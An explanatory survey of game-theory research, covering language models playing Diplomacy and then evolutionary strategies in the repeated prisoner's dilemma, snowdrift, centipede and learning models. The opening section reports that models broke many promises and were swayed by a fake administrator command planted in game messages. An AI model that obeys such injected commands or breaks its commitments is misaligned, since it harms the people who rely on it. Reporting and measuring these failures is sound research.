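Researchers also test general-purpose language models with no special training for Diplomacy. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish a minimal version of the game. Later that year, Duffy and colleagues got much smaller models to play complete games by giving them a text description of the board that listed each unit's legal moves, nearest enemies and nearest free centres.

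Each model played France in 20 games with negotiation, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score combined years survived, supply centres held and a bonus for an early win. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, just ahead of Kimi K2 with 40.6, and the lowest score listed was 29.4. The game engine rejected 6 to 14 per cent of orders as invalid.

One systematic error was passivity. Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold 59 per cent of the time. Instructions that strongly urged it to attack reduced this to 24 per cent. With the same instructions, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. The main comparison used the basic instructions, so its six opponents were probably easier to beat than they would have been if urged to attack.

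The models also broke many of their promises. In a smaller analysis of four models, the share broken ranged from 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51 per cent for Kimi K2. Most of the models broke promises to support another unit more often than any other kind, at rates of 66 to 76 per cent. Some of these broken promises may have been mistakes rather than betrayals, because the models often got support orders wrong.

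They were also easy to manipulate. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which Mistral-Small played the other powers, all of which regarded Turkey as an enemy. Putting a fake command from an administrator in Turkey's messages softened that hostility in 31 per cent of attempts, and lying softened it in 11 per cent.

None of these games included people, so they do not show how the models would compare with Cicero. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared three small open models with people, but only on their messages. The models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Further training on 18,420 human messages, taken from turns after which the player gained centres, made the models' style more like that of people. Li and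 colleagues did not test whether this training helped the models win.

Language models still have difficulty predicting other players. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested them as simulators of Diplomacy. DipNet chose the orders, and the language model predicted the next board from one player's orders alone, so it had to guess what the other six would do. The researchers then replayed that player's orders in the real game, against opponents who could respond. For every model tested, the plans succeeded less often there than in the simulation.

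## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with mistakes: which strategies survive

A Diplomacy player who breaks a promise gains immediately but may lose an ally's help later. The repeated prisoner's dilemma reduces this conflict to two players with two actions each, making it simple enough to study in whole populations. In each round, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table gives the row player's payoff first.

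| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect, and each scores 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. When the game repeats and neither player knows which round will be the last, cooperation can be worthwhile because each player can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other has done.

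### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs for this game and had every program play all the others. Tit-for-tat, the simplest of the 14 programs, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament with more than 60 entries.

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent. In a 200-round match against a program that always defects, it loses 199 to 204. But two copies of tit-for-tat earn 600 points each, while two defectors earn 200. In a large population of these two strategies, tit-for-tat therefore earns more than the average once its share exceeds 1 in 397.

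Axelrod also simulated what would happen if successful entries multiplied, much as in the replicator equation. Tit-for-tat became the most common strategy. The share of an entry called Harrington, which tried to exploit others and had finished eighth in the second tournament, grew for about 200 generations. By then the weak entries it depended on were disappearing, and it declined too.

### What one mistake does to tit-for-tat

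These tournaments had no noise, or accidental changes to players' intended moves. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake. The other copies the defection in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round.

Another mistake ends the alternation, but it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. In the long run the players spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating and a quarter defecting, so each earns

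½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25.

This is what they would earn by tossing coins, and it holds for any error rate above zero. A lower rate only delays the decline. With 1 per cent noise, a 200-round match contains four mistakes on average, and these reduce the average payoff from 3 to 2.46.

### Three repairs

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability q. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but also makes defecting more attractive. Consider an opponent who defects once and then cooperates again. The defection earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat retaliates with probability 1 − q, and the opponent then gets 0 instead of 3. The defection doesn't pay if

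3(1 − q) ≥ 2, or q ≤ 1/3.

Against a player who forgives each defection with probability q, an opponent who always defects averages 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. This is no more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, as long as q is at most 1/2. Another condition limits q to 1/3, so that is the most forgiveness that is safe with these payoffs. When two players both forgive at this rate, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series.

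Contrite tit-for-tat keeps track of who is to blame. A player who has defected by mistake accepts one retaliation without answering it, and both then cooperate again. This works only if both players agree on what happened. If one player misreads the other's cooperation as defection and retaliates, the other sees no reason for the retaliation and defects in return.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. If one of two such players defects by mistake, it earns 5 and defects again, while the other earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

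The table compares the strategies in long matches with 1 per cent noise.

| Strategy | Average between two copies | What a constant defector earns against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.07 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 1.07 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 2.97 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.99 |

Win-stay lose-shift is vulnerable to constant defectors because it cooperates with them every other round. With these payoffs, a defector in a population of win-stay lose-shift players earns slightly more than they do, and so can spread. A more cautious version prevents this by resuming cooperation after mutual defection only 90 per cent of the time. The defector then earns 2.88, less than the 2.94 that two copies of the cautious version average together.

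### The order of succession

In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*, from 1992, the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population that started with a random mix of strategies that respond only to the other player's last move. Strategies close to constant defection spread first, at the expense of those that cooperated too readily. Once those cooperators were nearly gone, a small group playing almost exactly tit-for-tat began to grow, because its members earned more with each other than the defectors did. Generous tit-for-tat then replaced tit-for-tat and remained.

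In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Nowak and Sigmund let strategies respond to the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, and kept adding new mutants. Evolution no longer ended with generosity. Where everyone is generous, players who cooperate unconditionally do almost equally well, so their number can rise by chance. When there are enough of them, defectors return and the sequence starts again. *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) showed that the shares of the strategies can keep oscillating, sometimes chaotically.

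Win-stay lose-shift can stop this cycle. If it defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot accumulate. In the simulations it did unexpectedly well and outperformed tit-for-tat. However, it does badly among defectors and needs tit-for-tat or a similar strategy to reduce their numbers first.

Other researchers have found much the same with different set-ups. Baek and Kim (2008), in *Intelligent tit-for-tat in the iterated prisoner's dilemma game*, placed players on a grid, where they copied more successful neighbours. The players used all 32 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round. When players misremembered 1 per cent of moves, win-stay lose-shift often took over the whole grid. But Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, a review of the first 15 years of this work, concluded that changing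 any of the game's many parameters changes the outcome.

### Extortion

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised the field with a set of strategies that tie the two players' payoffs together. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player can force the long-run payoffs to satisfy

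own payoff − 1 = χ × (opponent's payoff − 1),

whatever the opponent does. Both sides of the equation measure gains over mutual defection. With an extortion factor χ of 2, the opponent gains half as much as the extortioner.

Such a strategy needs to remember only the last round. For χ = 2, one version cooperates with these probabilities:

- 8/9 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the opponent defected
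- 1/3 after it defected and the opponent cooperated
- 0 after both defected

If the opponent never cooperates, both players get 1. If it cooperates at random half the time, it gets 1.74 and the extortioner gets 2.47. If it always cooperates, it gets 2.25 and the extortioner gets 3.5. An opponent that simply adjusts its play to raise its own payoff will therefore come to cooperate every time, although this benefits the extortioner twice as much. Press and Dyson argued that only an opponent that understands what the extortioner is doing can do better, by refusing to cooperate until the terms improve.

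### Why extortioners fail in large populations

When two extortioners meet, each would have to gain twice as much as the other. This is possible only if neither gains anything, so both get 1. An extortioner therefore does worse as it spreads, because it meets copies of itself more often.

Win-stay lose-shift shows the effect clearly. Against the extortioner above, it gets 1.63 and the extortioner gets 2.25, so it loses the match. But two win-stay lose-shift players earn 3 each. If a share x of a large population are extortioners, the average payoffs are

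- extortioner: x + 2.25(1 − x)
- win-stay lose-shift: 1.63x + 3(1 − x)

The second is higher for every x, so extortioners die out from any starting point.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), Adami and Hintze found the same for a related strategy, which holds every opponent to a payoff of exactly 2. It beat win-stay lose-shift by 2.45 to 2 in each match, but win-stay lose-shift drove it to extinction in both the replicator equation and a simulated population of 1,024. Adami and Hintze also considered players with a tag that lets them cooperate with their own kind and coerce everyone else. These players could displace constant defectors if they started as more than a fifth of the population. The advantage would probably not last, since other players could evolve to copy the tag.

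Population size matters because in a very small group, beating one's neighbour is almost the same as beating the average. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that win-stay lose-shift always earns more than an extortioner when the population has more than 1 + χ members, which is three for the extortioner above. When the study allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, selection stopped favouring extortion once the population reached about ten members.

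Extortioners can still influence a large population. In a population of constant defectors, they earn the same as the defectors, so they can replace them by chance. Win-stay lose-shift can then replace the extortioners. Hilbe and colleagues call extortioners catalysts for cooperation. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) reports a similar role for them among players who interact only with their neighbours.

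Extortion can last when the two players come from separate populations, such as hosts and their microbes, because extortioners then never meet each other. The population that evolves more slowly has the advantage. In one simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, the microbes adapted quickly to their host and came to cooperate, while the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90 per cent of the gains.

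### Generosity

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that link the payoffs in the opposite way:

3 − own payoff = k × (3 − opponent's payoff), with k greater than 1.

If anything disturbs mutual cooperation, the generous player loses more than the opponent. One such strategy, with k = 2, always cooperates after the opponent cooperates. After the opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it also defected. Against a constant defector it scores 0.78, while the defector scores 1.89, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

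Under weak selection, no newcomer has a better than neutral chance of replacing a generous strategy of this kind in a population of N if k is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). That limit is 1.97 for 100 members and approaches 2 as N grows. Stewart and Plotkin proved this for the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up some payoff to give the other player a larger benefit. They then simulated populations of 100 players who started as extortioners and could adopt any strategy that ties the payoffs together, and the populations evolved to generosity. When players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round, the population spent over 100 times as long near these robust generous strategies as it would have by chance.

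*The Art of War* (Lee, Harper and Fryer, 2014) measured how often a single newcomer takes over a population of 100 in the donation game with 5 per cent noise. The table shows the newcomer's chance divided by the chance for a newcomer that is neither better nor worse than the residents, so a number above 1 means selection favours the newcomer. "Generous" means a strategy with k = 2.

| Newcomer | Always defect | Tit-for-tat | Generous | Always cooperate | Win-stay lose-shift | Extortioner |
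|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | – | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.7 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Generous | 0.9 | 24 | – | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 49 | 21 | – | 0 | 55 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 35 | – | 21 |
| Extortioner | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Inference player | 5.5 | 44 | 16 | 58 | 2.0 | 51 |

The first four rows show Nowak and Sigmund's cycle, in which tit-for-tat replaces defectors, generous players replace tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators replace generous players, and defectors replace unconditional cooperators. Extortioners can invade only defectors, and every other strategy except constant defection can displace them. Of the six simple strategies, only win-stay lose-shift resists all the others.

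Lee and colleagues' inference player invades every strategy in the table, and none of them took over a population of inference players. It spends its first ten rounds with each opponent choosing the moves that reveal the most about that opponent's strategy. It then cooperates with opponents that seem to be inference players too. Against all others, it uses the strategy that gives inference players the largest advantage over the opponent's type. This often means cooperating with the residents while inference players are rare and defecting against them later.

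### Recognising one's own kind

Other successful entries have relied on recognition too. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, describe how a University of Southampton team won a 2004 tournament marking the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work. The rules allowed multiple entries, so the team submitted 60 programs that could recognise each other and then helped one of the group score highly. Three of the programs took the top three places.

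Such signals can also evolve without being designed. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) calculated how each pair of 164 strategies fares in a Moran process and trained new strategies to do well in it. Some of these developed a handshake, an opening series of moves that lets them recognize their own kind. Strategies with handshakes were the best at resisting invasion, while those trained only to earn as much as possible were the best invaders.

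*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* presents CAPRI, a strategy that bases each move on the previous three rounds. It cooperates with copies of itself even after mistakes, and in the long run no opponent can outscore it. Much like contrite tit-for-tat, it accepts punishment for its own mistakes and punishes a defection once, but it defects in any situation its rules don't cover. In simulations, it dominated the other strategies under a wide range of conditions.

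### Large tournaments with noise

Some recent tournaments have been much larger than Axelrod's. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) ran a tournament with 176 strategies and 200-round matches. They repeated it 50,000 times without noise and 50,000 times with 5 per cent noise.

Without noise, the top 11 were all strategies that the researchers had trained by trial and error, such as lookup tables and small neural networks. The best averaged 2.96 a round. With noise, DBS had the best average, 2.57. Tsz-Chiu Au and Dana Nau designed it in 2006 for noisy games. DBS builds a model of the opponent's rule from its past moves. If a move breaks the rule, DBS treats it as an accident at first, and revises the model only if the deviation continues. It won at least three-quarters of the noisy tournaments. Two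 strategies trained with noise came next, with averages of 2.53 and 2.52. DBS did not win, though, when the noise was only 1 per cent.

Harper and colleagues also counted how many opponents each strategy outscored. Without noise, the constant defector outscored about 162 of its 175 opponents, and extortioners outscored about 150. The 11 best strategies outscored only 34 to 57, but no defector or extortioner came near them in total points.

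Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, also varied which strategies competed, running about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Of these tournaments, 1,150 had a fixed number of rounds and noise of up to 10 per cent. DBS won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered. It also did well without noise, as did a strategy trained with 5 per cent noise. No strategy did well in every type of tournament.

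Axelrod drew four lessons from his results: don't try to outscore the other player, don't defect first, return both cooperation and defection, and don't be too clever. The winners in the new tournaments followed only some of this advice. Most cooperated about as often as the average entry in their tournament, so they cooperated less when there was noise. After the other player defected against them, they typically cooperated again about half the time, and few winners of noisy tournaments never forgave. They were also somewhat exploitative, and many used complicated rules.

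The winners had these habits, but that doesn't prove the habits made them win. Across all entries in the noisy tournaments, those that forgave more tended to finish lower. This may be because many forgiving entries forgive everyone, while a strategy such as DBS first tries to find out whether a defection was an accident. Like PopRL in rock-paper-scissors, the trained strategies also had the advantage of having practised against many of the same opponents.

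### The Bayesian reciprocator

DBS predicts what an opponent will do. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that instead infers what other players value. Their Bayesian reciprocator chooses the action that maximises

own payoff + Σ (other player's payoff × probability that this player is also a reciprocator),

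where the sum runs over all the other players. It starts by giving each of them a 50 per cent chance of being a reciprocator and divides the rest among the other possible types, such as selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's equally. After each action, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, allowing for the chance that the action was a mistake.

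Suppose Bob and Alice are both reciprocators who take turns deciding whether to pay 1 to give the other 3, and the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent. A reciprocator gives if −1 + 3B is positive, where B is the probability that the other is a reciprocator, so B must be above 1/3.

1. Bob fails to give by mistake. The probability that he is a reciprocator falls from 50 to 9 per cent.
2. Alice therefore doesn't give. A reciprocator in her position would do the same, so her own probability rises to 66 per cent.
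3. Bob gives. His probability returns to 50 per cent.
4. Alice gives, and cooperation resumes.

The pair recovers after one retaliation, like two contrite tit-for-tat players, although neither follows an explicit rule for doing so. This works because each player considers what the other must have believed. Otherwise, Bob would mistake Alice's justified refusal for selfishness. As evidence in a partner's favor builds up, a single mistake matters less, so a reciprocator forgives old partners more readily than new ones. A reciprocator also stops valuing the payoffs of players it identifies as altruists, because they help selfish players too.

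The agent doesn't need actions labelled "cooperate" and "defect", so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested it in a stream of games with changing costs, benefits and numbers of options. Populations of ten contained reciprocators, selfish players and altruists, and strategies spread by a Moran process with occasional mutations. With 2.5 per cent noise, reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions, they remained more common than selfish players until noise reached about 30 per cent.

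Reciprocators also spread when no pair met twice but everyone could watch everyone else. In that setting they tolerated error rates above 20 per cent in actions but much lower rates in observations, because each reciprocator assumes that others saw what it saw. Selfish players took over when 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reciprocator competed against constant defection, constant cooperation, tit-for-tat and its generous version, win-stay lose-shift, an extortioner, and Forgiver, which retaliates once and then cooperates again. In populations of 100, the reciprocator was the most common strategy for nearly every combination of noise, match length and benefit that the researchers tried. Cooperation broke down above 10 per cent noise without the reciprocator, but survived two to three times as much noise when it was present. Defectors still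 prevailed when matches were very short or cooperation brought little benefit.

Changing the initial 50 per cent made little difference to the results. A stronger assumption is that the reciprocator's starting list of possible types includes every rival in the simulation. Ganzfried's work on opponent models in poker suggests that an opponent outside such a list could mislead the reciprocator, even after many rounds. The published comparisons leave out DBS and the inference player, the two agents that interpret an opponent's mistakes most like the reciprocator does.

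## Snowdrift and centipede games: whether selection favours better reasoners

The Bayesian reciprocator spread because it could work out what other players valued. Agents that reason or learn better can usually choose better actions. Economists and biologists have tested whether selection favours these abilities by letting them evolve in models. Better reasoners take over in some models, but in others worse reasoners survive alongside them or even replace them.

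### Familiar and unfamiliar games

Game theorists usually assume that players are highly intelligent. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, looked for an evolutionary reason to do so. His population contains "dumb" players, each of whom plays one fixed action, and a hierarchy of smart players. Smart-1 players know how many dumb players choose each action, and rule out any action that could not be a best response given those numbers. Smart-2 players also know what smart-1 players do, and so on, much as in level-k reasoning. Each type's share of the population changes much as in the replicator equation.

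In games where this kind of reasoning leaves only one sensible action, everyone eventually plays it, but the smart players do not take over. Dumb players who always chose that action survive alongside them because, as Stahl puts it, "being right is just as good as being smart". In the guessing game from earlier, once everyone else guesses 0, someone who always guesses 0 without thinking would do as well as someone who has worked out why. Mohlin (2009) let the types in the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models evolve and also found that, under plausible assumptions, several fairly unsophisticated types coexist.

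A poor reasoner's luck lasts only while the game stays the same, so Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, studied games in which players move in a fixed order but new outcomes keep appearing at the end points. Each player knows how much it values every outcome, but not how much the others do.

Suppose the first player goes left or right, and the second player then picks one of two outcomes on that side. The left outcomes are worth 10 and 0 to the first player, and the right outcomes are worth 6 and 5. A naive first player new to this game can use only its own payoffs to decide, and might go right because the average there is higher. A sophisticated one may have seen second players choose between the same two left outcomes in another game. If they picked the one worth 10 to the first player, the sophisticated player knows to go left.

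Knowledge of preferences carries over to new games, and there are far fewer preferences to learn than games. With 100 possible outcomes, the second player has 4,950 pairs to rank, but there are 100 million ways to assign outcomes to the four end points, each a different game. Adding one more outcome creates 100 new pairs and about 4 million new games.

Robalino and Robson assume that the number of games played before the next outcome appears is the number of existing outcomes raised to a power α. With two actions per move, they prove that if α is between 1 and 3, players who learn others' preferences and work backwards from the end of the game take over every role except the last mover's, which requires no such knowledge. This holds even if learning itself slightly reduces a player's payoff. When α is below 1, new outcomes appear too fast for anyone to learn others' preferences. When α is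 above 3, some naive players have already seen most of the games they face and may do just as well.

The proof also requires a large population in each role, with new random opponents for every game. No single player can then influence what future opponents expect, so nobody gains by acting against their own preferences to mislead those opponents. Two players who keep meeting can influence each other's expectations, which can make it an advantage to learn less well.

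### When the quality of learning evolves

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, modelled pairs of players who play the same game for many rounds. In each round, one of the two, picked at random, compares its payoff π with the payoff π′ that its other action would have earned against the opponent's current action. It switches with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))),

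where β is its selection strength. This amounts to quantal response to the opponent's current action, with β as the precision, so a player with a β of 0 tosses a coin.

Most evolutionary models give every player the same fixed selection strength, β. Here each player has its own β. Players with higher average payoffs have more offspring, which inherit the parent's β with occasional small changes. Players lose no payoff for learning more precisely. Each population started at β = 0 and played one of three games. The table shows the payoffs to one player.

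| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate against a defector | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Defect against a cooperator | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to β | Rises without limit | Settles at about 5.58 | Reaches about 3.01, then the population splits |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 0.4 or 0.5 more than cooperating, so a more precise learner defects more often and exploits a less precise one. A player with β = 5 averages 0.34 against a player with β = 2, who averages −0.01. Selection therefore keeps raising β, even though this lowers the average payoff from 0.475, when all players choose at random, towards 0.

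The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Each player therefore wants to defect while the other cooperates. When a noisy learner with a β of 5 meets a precise one with a β of 15, the noisy learner gets this outcome in 54 per cent of rounds and the precise one in 30 per cent. The noisy learner's average payoff is 0.86, compared with 0.52 for the precise one.

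To see why, suppose that the noisy player is cooperating and the precise one is defecting:

1. The noisy player earns 0.1 and would get 0 by defecting too. Defecting is a mistake, but a cheap one, and the noisy player makes it 38 per cent of the time when it reconsiders. A precise player in the same position would do so only 18 per cent of the time.
2. Both players now defect and get 0. If the precise player reconsiders next, it gives in and cooperates with a probability of 82 per cent. The noisy player would give in with a probability of 62 per cent.
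3. If the precise player gives in, the noisy player earns 1.5. Going back to cooperation would cost it 0.5, and it makes this more expensive mistake only 8 per cent of the time.

The noisy player doesn't plan this. Couto and colleagues compare its noise to a commitment device, because it makes the player act against its immediate interest and leaves a more rational opponent to adjust. The leader in a Stackelberg game gains similarly by announcing its strategy first.

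A precise opponent would also do better with a β of 5. The choice between selection strengths of 5 and 15 is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. A β of 5 earns more against either type, but two learners with a β of 15 average 0.72 each, while two with a β of 5 average 0.63.

Whether more noise helps depends on the opponent, however. Against a player with a β of 16, a β of 2 earns an average of 0.735, slightly more than the 0.727 earned by another β of 16. But against a player with a β of 2, a β of 16 earns 0.628 and a β of 2 earns only 0.618. Selection therefore settles on an intermediate β of 5.58. Players then average 0.63, a little less than the 0.65 they would get by tossing coins and well below the 0.8 that two perfectly precise learners would average.

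The errors also have to push the opponent towards cooperating. In this game they do, because a player loses only 0.1 by mistakenly defecting but 0.5 by mistakenly cooperating, so most mistakes are defections. If the two losses were swapped, most mistakes would help the opponent. Couto and colleagues found that β then rises without limit, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

In a stag hunt, each player does best by doing what the other does. With the payoffs above, a player loses only 0.1 by abandoning mutual cooperation but 0.8 by abandoning mutual defection. Two very precise learners therefore end up defecting almost all the time and earn close to 0. A player who chooses at random cooperates half the time, and a precise partner copies its choices, so each averages about 0.39. Two random players average 0.275. Each type does better with the other type than with its own, which lets the population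 split into a noisy group and a precise one. Unlike the rise of β in the prisoner's dilemma, this split eventually raises average payoffs.

Noise does not help in every stag hunt. If defecting by mistake loses a player more than cooperating by mistake, precise learners already settle on cooperation, and β keeps rising. In some prisoner's dilemmas, β stops at a finite value when defecting against a cooperator gains very little, because occasional cooperation can then encourage the other player to cooperate. The same three outcomes also appeared in three-player games in which players contribute to a shared good, although one player has less influence in a larger group.

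### Optimists in the centipede game

In *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied errors in reasoning about what an opponent will do. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to claim the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass. In their main version, the pot doubles with each pass.

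| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player takes at move 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second player takes at move 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| First player takes at move 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Second player takes at move 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| First player takes at move 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Second player takes at move 6 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Nobody takes | 25.6 | 6.4 |

At move 6, the second player gets 12.8 by taking and 6.4 by passing, so a rational player takes. A first player who foresees this takes at move 5. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so in equilibrium the first player takes immediately. People rarely play this way in experiments, especially when the pot grows.

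The model has five types of player, who take each role half the time:

- Equilibrium players take at their first opportunity.
- Non-reasoners aim for their own highest payoff and ignore what the other player might do. In the first role they always pass, and in the second they wait until move 6.
- Unbiased reasoners use level-k reasoning, with non-reasoners as level 0. At each step of reasoning, they replace the best response with another action, chosen at random, with probability ε.
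- Optimists reason in the same way, but their errors only make them plan to take later.
- Pessimists' errors only make them plan to take earlier.

A level-1 player who makes no error takes at move 5 in the first role and at move 6 in the second.

Saponara and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy more successful players. With ε at 0.19, the value that best fitted one experiment with people, level-1 optimists took over completely as selection became stronger. With ε at 0.06, fitted to another experiment, optimists made up over 60 per cent of the population under strong selection, and level 2 was the most common depth. Players at levels 4 and 5 disappeared even though deeper reasoning carried no penalty, because each extra step added another chance of error. In a related model described in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*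 (2026), level 2 can also dominate while higher levels quickly disappear.

The payoffs explain why optimists do well. When ε is 0.19, non-reasoners average 8.0 among themselves. A level-1 newcomer to that population averages 8.7 if it is an optimist, 8.3 if it is unbiased and 8.1 if it is a pessimist. Taking too late is the least harmful error here, because an optimist who fails to take at move 5 still gets 3.2, while a pessimist who takes at move 1 gets 0.4.

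Optimists cannot eliminate non-reasoners, though. Among level-1 optimists, a non-reasoner averages 5.5 and an optimist 5.0. The non-reasoner always passes in the first role, so it collects 25.6 whenever an optimist fails to take at move 6. Whichever type is rare does better, so under the replicator equation the population settles at about 60 per cent optimists and 40 per cent non-reasoners. The complete takeover came from a different calculation, which assumes new types are so rare that one type always takes over before the next appears. That method cannot show a lasting mixture, so the 60/40 result is a better guide to large populations.

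Equilibrium players never became established. Among non-reasoners they average only 0.6, since they end every game almost immediately. Even a population of only equilibrium players is fragile. A lone non-reasoner does worse than they do, averaging 0.15 to their 0.25, but if three of the 100 players are non-reasoners, those three do better than the rest because they average 8.0 when they meet each other.

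In an earlier model by Rand and Nowak, in which players made no reasoning errors, the equilibrium strategy won under strong selection. The optimists' success also depends on errors that selection cannot remove, because all the level-k types in Saponara and colleagues' model have the same ε. A player who reasoned accurately at level 1, which the model does not include, would average about 6.9 in the 60/40 population, while the two existing types average about 6.5. The model therefore shows that optimism can be the best way to err in this game, but not that it is better than accurate reasoning.

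The results also depend on the length of the game and the amount of noise. In a four-move game, optimists had no noticeable advantage. They made up more than half the population when the error rate ε was between 0.11 and 0.2 in a six-move game, and between 0.05 and 0.2 in an eight-move game. At higher error rates, reasoning of any kind became a disadvantage and non-reasoners spread. The right value of ε for people is uncertain. The two experiments used the same game but gave estimates of 0.19 and 0.06, and the model fitted the second experiment less well.

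### Wrong models of the world

The players in that model do not know whom they are facing. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) study agents that can recognise each other's type. Each agent has a model of the world, which may be wrong. It estimates the model's unknown parts from experience and best-responds to what it believes. The paper examines whether a few agents with a wrong model can earn more than a population whose model is correct.

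One of their examples is two firms that each choose how much to produce. Suppose the profit per unit is 12 minus the firms' total output. Two firms that know this each produce 4 units and earn 16. Now suppose one firm believes each unit lowers the price by only half as much as it really does. It produces 6 units. The other firm knows what to expect from this type of rival, so its best response is to produce only 3. The mistaken firm earns 6 × 3 = 18 and the correct one earns 3 × 3 = 9.

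Experience doesn't correct the mistake. The firm also estimates the profit per unit at zero output, and it settles on 7.5 instead of 12. With a total output of 9, its model predicts a profit of 7.5 − 0.5 × 9 = 3 per unit, which is what it observes.

The mistaken firm produces the same amount as a Stackelberg leader, and gains for the same reason. As in the snowdrift game, everyone is worse off once the error has spread. If all firms share it, they each produce 4.8 units and earn 11.5 instead of 16. A single firm with the correct model would earn even less, about 10.2, so the error persists.

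A fixed error may be a useful commitment in one game and a harmful one in another. He and Libgober prove that when agents face several sufficiently different games, a wrong model that lets agents keep learning from experience can beat the correct model even where no fixed false belief does. Their invading agents have an illusion of control. They believe that the result depends only on their own action, and they learn from experience which action seems best in each game. Their false beliefs are chosen so that the action that seems best is always the one a Stackelberg leader would commit to. If the result does depend only on an agent's own action, no wrong model can beat the correct one.

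Learning within a wrong model can also make the model's success depend on how common it is. He and Libgober describe an investment game in which each player invests a little or a lot. In one version, each gets 2 if both invest a little and 2.5 if both invest a lot. If only one invests a lot, that player gets 0.5 and the other gets 3. Investing a little is always better for the individual, so agents with the correct model invest a little. Agents with the wrong model overestimate how much the two investments reinforce each other, by an amount that depends on what they experience.

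When mistaken agents are rare, they invest a lot even with correct partners and get a payoff of 0.5, while correct agents get 2 from each other. When mistaken agents are common, they mostly observe high investment by both players, which reduces their error. They then invest a lot with each other and a little with correct agents, and average 2.5, while a correct newcomer gets 2. A few mistaken agents would therefore die out, but a large enough group could keep correct agents from spreading.

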